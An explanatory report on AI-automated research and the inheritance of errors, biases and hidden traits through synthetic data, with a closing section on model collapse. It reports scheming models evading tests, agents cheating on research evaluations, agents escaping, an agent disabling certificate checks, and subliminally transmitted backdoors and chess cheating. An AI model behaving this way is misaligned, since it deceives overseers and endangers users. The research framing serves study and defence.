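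The test had a score, so the lack of one cannot explain the poor results. The experiments were longer than the half-hour attempts in Anthropic's August study, and the agents had to find something new, whereas in that study a modest variation on a published technique could win. Having the idea was not the only difficulty, because two later models, GPT‑6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data and still did not match its results.

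Epoch AI's test also sets a high standard. The human method is one success from a field where many ideas fail and are never published. Nobody knows how often an expert with the same chips would have found something as good. The test covers a single discovery, and Owen and Bye expect newer models to improve quickly.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each question. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the result, instead of the test relying on a numerical score. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but these researchers rejected both pieces of research.

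This design avoids two weaknesses of other tests. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most benchmarks are limited to narrow tasks with easily checked results. Ordinary peer review of AI-written papers is the alternative, but it is overloaded and inconsistent. An author who has spent months on the same question can spot a weak answer much more reliably, but may be too hard on an approach unlike their own. Two papers are also too few to give a success rate.

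### Why errors could pass unseen

When someone notices that research is poor, the main harm is wasted money. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are more worried about research that looks convincing and is wrong. Their argument assumes that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging anything.

They distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but still easy to supervise, because people are good at it even though they cannot say exactly how they do it. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

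Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research has more tasks whose results are hard to check than capabilities research does. Developers can improve a model's mathematics by training it, testing it and adjusting the training, but they cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm to see whether it behaves well. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about how the powerful model would behave.

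They must also combine all their evidence into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be *scheming*, meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues a goal of its own. This estimate can be badly wrong even if every individual study is right.

For example, suppose developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and then ten studies find no sign of it. An honest model would pass every study, while a scheming model would have a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, so that a scheming model that passes one passes them all, they provide no more evidence than one study, and the chance falls only to about 11 per cent.

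People make mistakes like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more of them from AI systems doing research. Copies of one model share their training and therefore their blind spots. They also produce far more research, which leaves reviewers less time for each study and more possible connections to miss. And their mistakes may be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being examined that it is in a test. A human reviewer might not think to look for that.

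Training adds to the problem if people reward research that looks right to them, because this removes only the mistakes they can see. The resulting research may have fewer errors overall, but reviewers will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes of this kind. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because one overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

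For present-day systems, that is the weakest step in the argument. Companies find faults in released models and correct them, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped in July, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument applies fully only to models capable of causing irreversible harm. However, if developers use each model to assess the next, an early mistake could still affect later assessments.

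### Can developers build good enough tests?

Chen and colleagues reply that many alignment failures already have objective tests. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy does not need to persuade a person that its method works, because the test scores show whether it does. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating ideas to designing evaluations. On this view, researchers should turn as many fuzzy problems as they can into problems with objective tests and give those to agents.

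This is a sound way to divide the work now. In April, the researchers needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. But the two Anthropic studies show how hard it is to write a good test. A single benchmark for prompt injection looked reasonable, but the method that did best on it worsened results on another. The April researchers worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat, and the agents still cheated in ways nobody had foreseen.

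Deciding whether a test measures the right thing is itself a fuzzy task, so better tests shift the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe to test design rather than removing it. If people design the tests, they can at least focus on that step. The risk grows when agents start to design the tests as well. A flaw in a test would then affect all the research that used it, while the scores kept rising.

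Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong supervision could eventually help with fuzzy tasks too. People would give a strong model imperfect judgements about, say, which research projects are well designed, and the model would learn to judge better than they can. But to confirm that this had worked, developers would have to check the model's judgements on hard cases, which they could not do in the first place.

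Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in any plan to train agents on easy tasks and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. They also don't think that splitting a hard question into easier parts is enough, because some parts will still need judgement and existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

They do suggest ways to make progress. Researchers could set problems that an expert can check but a non-expert cannot, and see which kinds of AI help bring the non-expert closest to the right answer. They could also have agents work on research that people finished after the agents' training data ended, so that the true result is known, much as in Epoch AI's test. A third proposal is for one team to use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with its own agents, tries to find them. This would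 show which errors get past reviewers before anyone relies on such a collection to approve a new model.

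## Which errors and biases pass from one model to the next?

A later model can pick up an earlier model's uncaught mistakes by training on text the earlier model generated or by learning from a judge that rewards them. Some traits also pass through data that looks harmless. When one model checks another's work, mistakes that both models make go undetected and end up in the training data.

### Copied wording, facts and stereotypes

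OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an inherited habit in unusual detail. After the launch of GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit grew with later models, and by GPT‑5.4 the company could see a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did with other personality settings.

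OpenAI's staff then used Codex to compare training attempts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with attempts at the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the attempts that mentioned the creatures. The company gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when those instructions were absent.

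Text from earlier models, reused as fine-tuning data, probably spread the habit further. A search of GPT‑5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT‑5.4 did. Without a second GPT‑5.5 trained on cleaned data to compare it with, it is hard to say how much of that increase came from the reused text.

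OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT‑5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company told the model in its Codex instructions to avoid the words. Developers who start training each model before they fully understand the last one will often find such problems too late to keep them out of the next model's training.

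Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but false statements are harder to find because training on text rewards a model for predicting a false sentence just as it does for a true one. The early version of Claude 4 that repeated Claude 3's fabrications learned them from web pages in its training data, not from a faulty reward. A developer can reduce this risk by labelling generated text when it is made, so that later teams can leave it out or check it against sources.

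An earlier model can pass on stereotypes even when it only filters training data and writes none of it. Hong and colleagues point to research in which stereotyped associations in a filtering model carried over into the datasets it cleaned. Suppose a filter gives slightly lower scores to web pages written in a regional dialect. Each page it keeps may be excellent, so reading the final dataset would not reveal the problem. Developers have to examine the rejected pages and compare rejection rates for different groups.

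An inherited fault can also survive later training on good data. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that could rewrite its own instructions. Some of its practice tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for, and the agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A person could find this fault by reading the instructions and delete it, but a similar fault stored in a model's parameters would be much harder to remove.

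### Judges that prefer familiar answers

A biased judge model can affect a successor without giving it any text to copy. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain style, reinforcement learning makes the successor use that style more often. If the judge is also used to choose training data, the style becomes more common in the dataset.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model judges' choices with people's. GPT‑4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. GPT‑3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the study had too little data to establish whether GPT‑4 and Claude v1 really preferred their own answers.

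Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models may prefer their own writing because they recognise it. Without special training, GPT‑4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion.

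This is a problem for training because a student trained on a model's text starts to write like that model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) called the resulting bias *preference leakage*. They trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on answers from GPT‑4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, then had GPT‑4o and Gemini judge both. Each judge favoured its own student. They measured the bias by how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates, and it came to about 24 per cent. It fell to about 9 per cent when the judge and the teacher were different models from the same series, and to about 3 per cent when they came from different series by the same company. GPT‑4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no bias in the same kind of test.

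Many judges also prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and lengthened each by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT‑3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3 per cent of the time, and GPT‑4 did so 8.7 per cent of the time. These are old models, and GPT‑4's result suggests that better judges are harder to fool with padding. But the researchers tested only 23 answers, and a model in training gets far more chances to find a judge's weaknesses.

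Developers can use human labels to tell bias from a real difference in quality. Suppose a judge prefers model A's answer to model B's in 60 of 100 pairs. If people also choose A 60 times, A is probably better. If they choose A only 50 times, the judge may be giving it ten undeserved wins, although 100 pairs are too few to be sure. Developers can then correct the scores or change the judge. They can also compare answers of similar length, so that padding doesn't raise an answer's score.

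Using a judge from a different family than the models it evaluates removes the most obvious conflict of interest. For this reason, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) used a Llama model to sort the answers of Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models. Some researchers also average the scores of several judges from different companies. This works well against biases peculiar to one judge, but not against a bias that all of them share, such as a tendency to score confident answers higher.

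### A love of owls, hidden in numbers

*Subliminal learning* is the passing of a trait from one model to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. It may leave no evidence that a person would recognise, unlike copied errors and biased scores, which a careful person could detect. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 and published a version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026.

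In their best-known experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then give it a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the sequence. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format. They then take a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, fine-tune it on the remaining sequences, and ask this student for its favourite animal.

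Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time after the training, up from 12 per cent before. In another experiment, which produced the answer quoted in the headline, the teacher's harmful tendencies passed to the student in the same way.

The effect appeared when the teacher and student started from the same model, and mostly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues used two different models. They also proved that if the teacher and student start with the same parameters, one small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about, which helps explain the result.

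Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the argument. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On some unrelated task, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If the student tries to close this gap by gradient descent, with step size η, its first step is

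student's step = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by Δ, parameter by parameter, and add up the results:

Δ · (η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if the outputs do not reflect the trait at all, gets no push towards it.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as identical models with two parameters. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first parameter by 0.3 and its second by 0.1. When the models continue a number sequence, one output rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 higher than the student's. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.1, raises the student's first parameter by 0.05 and its second by 0.1. Both parameters rise,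 as the teacher's did, even though the student was trained only to match a number.

If the two models had started from different parameters, their outputs would differ for many reasons unrelated to owls. The student's step would mostly reflect those differences, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The theorem covers only the first small training step, while real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen found that transfer in small networks increased as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, then fell once the teacher was too far away for the approximation to hold.

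Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a full training run. They used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same parameters but learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then identified 55 per cent of digits correctly without having trained on any images of them, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

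In about 78 per cent of the student's training steps, copying the spare outputs also pushed it towards recognising digits. The push was tiny, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But when Kitkana and Arora removed this part of every step, the student's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, though it still copied the spare outputs as well as before.

This remedy is precise, but a developer can use it only for a trait they already know how to measure. A milder remedy, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then gradually relaxes that constraint, doesn't require this knowledge. It lowered accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent.

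*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses similar mathematics to explain why noise carries the signal better than real images. Real images resemble one another and exercise only part of the network, while noise affects all of it.

### When do hidden traits pass on?

Researchers repeated the number experiment several times in 2026, and the results varied widely between models. Van der Weijden and colleagues had each teacher write 30,000 sequences and kept 10,000. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5‑7B, weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral. In one Qwen experiment, Donald Trump was the favourite politician in about 78 per cent of the student's answers, against 0.06 per cent for a student trained on ordinary numbers. For a few preferences the effect reversed, and the animal appeared in the student's answers less often than before.

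The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell numbers generated by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so screening the data this way would have found almost nothing.

The method of fine-tuning strongly affects subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a student named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time with the smallest possible add-on and 3 per cent of the time with full fine-tuning.

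But Feng and colleagues concluded that LoRA was only one example of a broader cause, *regularisation*, which means any technique that limits how freely a model can change to fit its training data. They found that regularisation let more unwanted traits through, although developers might expect it to keep them out. When they penalised large changes to the parameters, large add-ons also picked up the love of cats. More unique data had a similar effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of it than a small add-on did, so full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence for a developer with a very large synthetic dataset. One possible explanation is that regularisation favours simple solutions, and "behave as if you love cats" is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising thousands of small quirks.

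Tests can miss a trait that has passed from teacher to student. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen student with an instruction that called it ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, 97.9 per cent of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. The figure was 13 per cent with no instruction and 0.9 per cent with Qwen's usual instruction. Some students trained by Feng and colleagues answered "Qwen" when asked directly for their favourite animal, but still put the teacher's animal into their stories.

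*How similar do teacher and student have to be?* Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small open models that differ in only one or two respects, such as their starting parameters or the order of their training data. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
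| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

More than 5 per cent of students scored above every control, which would rarely happen by chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared starting point. The effect is far larger with one, however. The theorem explains why transfer should happen between copies of one model, but it does not rule out transfer between different models. Conditions for transfer are most favourable when a company fine-tunes several releases from the same pretrained model.

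### More than favourite animals

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gave some reason to think that only simple traits pass from one model to the next. Instructing a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. A student model trained on numbers generated by the instructed model learns a similar pattern. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the pattern did not change the model's stated favourite, and those preferences did not pass to students. Different models represent the same idea with different patterns, which would explain why traits transfer only weakly between them.

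In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), who include some of the original researchers, then found that more complicated traits can pass on. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases and had it answer ordinary questions unrelated to spelling. After a student was trained on those answers, its letter-counting score rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. The best steering vector they found reached only 48.8 per cent, so a single pattern does not seem to account for everything the student learned.

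Two of their other results matter more for safety. In one, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A hidden rule like this is called a *backdoor*, and testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find it.

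In the other, the researchers had steered the teacher model to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat.

Some of these results required carefully chosen methods. The chess students, for instance, learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, rather than from only the numbers it generated. In another experiment, a student learned part of an arbitrary mathematical function from such probabilities but none of it from the teacher's text. The experiments therefore show that such traits can pass between models, but they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary development.

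However, developers do train on probabilities in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues found that this method also passes on preferences, more consistently and with less training than number sequences do. Training repeatedly on a few hundred different texts produced about 90 per cent of the effect of using 20,000.

A trait can enter a model through the choice of training data alone. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, took lists of truly random numbers instead of a teacher model's output, estimated how each number would affect the model's favourite animal, and left selected ones out of training. This changed the animals that models named. The result is preliminary, and the useful numbers differed from model to model, but it means that a model used only to select data could in principle pass on a preference.

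There is no simple way to clean such data. Rewriting it may help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, and when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number about as often, between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect survived in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

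The safest measure is to avoid teachers with known faults and, where possible, to take data from a model with a different starting point. Developers can also train a control student on data from a teacher without the suspected trait, then compare the two students on a wide range of tasks. This comparison would be much less useful for finding a trait that nobody has thought to look for.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

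A checker with different strengths from the writer can remove most errors from generated data. The filter in the earlier example caught 90 per cent of the wrong answers, and only 2.7 per cent of the answers left in the dataset were wrong.

Now suppose the checker is a close relative of the model that wrote the data. There are again 100,000 items, of which 20,000 are wrong. The checker rejects 10 per cent of the right ones by mistake, as before, but it shares many of the writer's misconceptions and catches only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 72,000 right answers and 14,000 wrong ones:

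14,000 / 86,000 ≈ 16 per cent wrong

The checker has discarded 14,000 items and barely improved the data. A second checker with the same error rates but independent mistakes would reduce the share to about 13 per cent. If the second checker made the same judgements as the first, it would remove nothing more, and the developer might wrongly take its agreement as confirmation.

How alike are different models' mistakes? Two good models will agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one that in simplified form is

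similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64 per cent of questions and they will choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so they will agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

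Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. They also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and reported the same trend, including among models from different companies. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

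Some of this similarity may come from harmless causes, such as questions with faulty answer keys. Very accurate models also tend to miss only hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Whatever the cause, a model used as a checker is likely to miss mistakes it shares with the model it checks. Choosing a checker from another company is a sensible start, but measuring how often it misses the other model's particular mistakes would be better.

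People can make that measurement without checking every item. If experts examined a random sample of 500 of the 86,000 remaining items, they would find about 81 wrong ones on average. The developer could then estimate the error rate at roughly 16 per cent, give or take 3 points, and see that the checker had failed. This works only where the experts can recognise the errors.

### Training a model to agree with itself

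Where correct answers are scarce, developers sometimes use *consistency training*, which rewards a model for giving the same answer to different versions of a question or on repeated attempts. It can remove careless mistakes and make the model less easily swayed by irrelevant details, but Africa and Mani (2026) found that it can entrench misaligned tendencies.

Training a model on the majority of its own answers can amplify a bias. Suppose a model flatters users in 70 per cent of its answers to a certain kind of request. A developer has it answer each request five times, then trains it to always give whichever kind of answer, flattering or not, was in the majority. If the attempts are independent, the majority is flattering about 84 per cent of the time. If the model learns this perfectly and the developer repeats the process, the figure rises to about 97 per cent. If the model had started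 at 30 per cent, the same two rounds would have reduced flattery to about 3 per cent.

In this example, consistency training strengthens whatever the model already does most of the time. It would help a model that is usually honest and harm one that is not, so developers should correct a bad tendency before they train for consistency. Any bad tendency that remains is also harder to detect afterwards, because testers would no longer see the model behave well on some occasions and badly on others.

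### Tracing a fault to its source

OpenAI could find the source of the goblins because it had the rewards, the training attempts and the fine-tuning data. Someone using a model built from dozens of other companies' models and datasets doesn't have that information. Hong and colleagues propose *model maps*, family trees that record every known model, dataset, website and test that contributed to a model. Each link has one of 13 types, such as writing data, filtering it or passing on parameters.

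Their maps of 15 model families contain 1,161 items and 2,778 links, some of them nine steps away from the final model. The map for Olmo 3 alone has 681 items and 1,357 links. If Olmo 3 repeated an odd false claim, an investigator could follow the links back to the models that wrote or selected its data and check which of them made the same claim. If researchers found a serious fault in a popular filter, they could also use the maps to list the models that might have inherited it.

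Recording the type of each link also helps identify where to test for hidden traits. If one model both wrote the training data and supplied the student's starting parameters, the pair deserves closer testing because it meets the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest.

A map can only narrow the search for a fault's source. To show that a particular dataset caused the fault, someone would still have to train a model without that dataset, which may be affordable for a small model but not for a large one. The maps also miss whatever companies don't disclose. They leave out some connections, such as one model writing another's training code, because there is little evidence so far that these affect the final model's output.

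## Does repeated training on model output make models worse?

Training data with no false claims or hidden traits can still make models worse over many generations, because each model learns from a limited sample of what the last one produced. Rare material tends to drop out of the sample, so the next model can't learn it. This gradual loss is called model collapse, and DeepSeek filters its web data to avoid it.

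### The simplest case

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of M people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to them. The curve has two parameters, the mean and the variance, and the variance measures how widely the heights spread. The researcher then draws M invented heights from the curve, throws away the real ones, fits a new curve to the invented heights and repeats the process.

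The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the heights from their own mean. It tends to be slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average, each round multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/M, so after *t* rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/M)<sup>*t*</sup> × original variance

With M = 100, each round removes 1 per cent of the variance on average, and after 100 rounds about 37 per cent is left. With M = 10,000, 100 rounds would remove only 1 per cent.

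Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still shrinks towards zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one round of each would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant, while the variance in a typical run shrinks. With M = 100, a typical run has about 36 per cent of its variance left after 100 rounds, even with the correction.

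Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a text, and each round of training uses a random sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample doesn't include the word is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. A word ten times as common would be missing from only about one sample in 23,000. If the next model copies the word frequencies in its sample, a missing word gets a probability of zero and can never return. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before a word is lost is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred ten times has at least a 63 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds, and one that occurred 1,000 times has at least the same chance of lasting 1,000 rounds.

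### The experiment that made collapse famous

The worry became widely known in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They fine-tuned OPT‑125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the dataset, and these continuations replaced the original text as training data for the next generation.

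The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average penalty −ln *p*. A perplexity of 34 means that the average penalty is the same as if the model had given each correct token a probability of 1/34. The model trained on real text scored 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained without any original text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

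When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance fell only slightly, although these models trained for twice as many passes through the data.

The way the models generated text may have made the damage worse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes some variety before the next model is trained.

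### Replacing data or adding to it

Developers do not normally throw away their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data each round with *accumulation*, which adds generated data to everything already collected. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. With replacement, the models' error on held-out stories rose from one round to the next, and it rose faster when the text was generated at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose likely words more often. With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell.

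They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *E*₁ is the error of the first model, trained on real data, the error of the *n*th is

with replacement: *E*₁ × *n*

with accumulation: *E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) ≤ *E*₁ × π²/6

When each round's data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the full amount of new noise. When the data accumulates instead, the data from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so it shifts the model by only 1/*i* as much, and the squared shift is 1/*i*² as large. The sum of these 1/*i*² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

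The larger dataset explains only part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a version in which the dataset grows just as fast but the latest model generates all of it. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's:

| Models trained | Replacement | Growing dataset, all generated | Accumulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
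| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | grows without limit | grows without limit, slowly | 1.64 |

Keeping the original data therefore matters in its own right, but it did not prevent all damage. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces and kept all the earlier data, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Keeping all the data also means each round of training takes more compute. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models trained on fixed-size subsets of the accumulated data can still degrade.

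Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

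### How much real data is enough?

An upper bound on error is not enough for a developer who wants each model to be better than the last. In the linear case, if model output accumulates without new real data, every later model is slightly worse than the first. A more realistic theory has to include the new human text that becomes available over time.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse what they call *contaminated recursive training*. In each round, the developer adds a batch of new real data mixed with output from the latest model, then trains on everything collected so far without separating the two. After *t* rounds, the model's distance from the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as

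*t*<sup>−min(*p*, *q*, α)</sup>

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. Here α is the share of real data in each batch, and *p* is how fast the model would learn from real data alone, where *n* examples bring the error down in proportion to *n*<sup>−*p*</sup>. The real data may itself be biased, for instance by leaving out some groups of people, and *q* is how fast developers correct that bias. The smallest of the three sets the guaranteed pace.

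Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8. If 60 per cent of each batch is real, *p* is the smallest of the three, and halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds, the same as with no generated data. If only 10 per cent is real, halving the error can take 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as many rounds. More real data would not help if bias correction were the slowest of the three. Without any correction, the model converges on the biased distribution.

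This formula only guarantees a minimum rate, so the error could shrink faster. But Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found that the exact rate for the mean of a normal distribution matches the formula with *p* = 0.5. Generated data does little harm until it makes up more than half of each batch, after which the harm rises steeply. In their calculations, a pool of a million samples, 90 per cent of them generated, was only as useful as around 100 real samples, even though it contained about 100,000. A developer who could identify and remove the generated samples would therefore benefit greatly.

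Turgeman and Tirer also proved that the estimate still converges if the share of real data falls towards zero slowly enough. But this is of little practical use, because when 1 per cent of the data is real, halving the squared error would take about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much data.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a seemingly more pessimistic result, a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two theories probably reach different conclusions because they assume different sources of synthetic data. If the data always comes from the same flawed model, its errors never shrink, and they limit how much a model trained on it can improve. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, each round's data comes from a better model than the previous round's.

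Wang and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuning it for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. With no real data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10 per cent real data in each round, the output stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting real text. This is encouraging, but the model was tiny by current standards, and the theory does not directly cover the −ln *p* penalty of pretraining.

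### Selecting the good output

The theories above assume that developers train on everything a model produces. In practice, developers can check the output first, and a good checker adds information that the model lacks.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a matrix. Its single best guess was right 20.2 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right 60.4 per cent of the time, but the model could not reliably pick it out, and the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2 per cent of the time.

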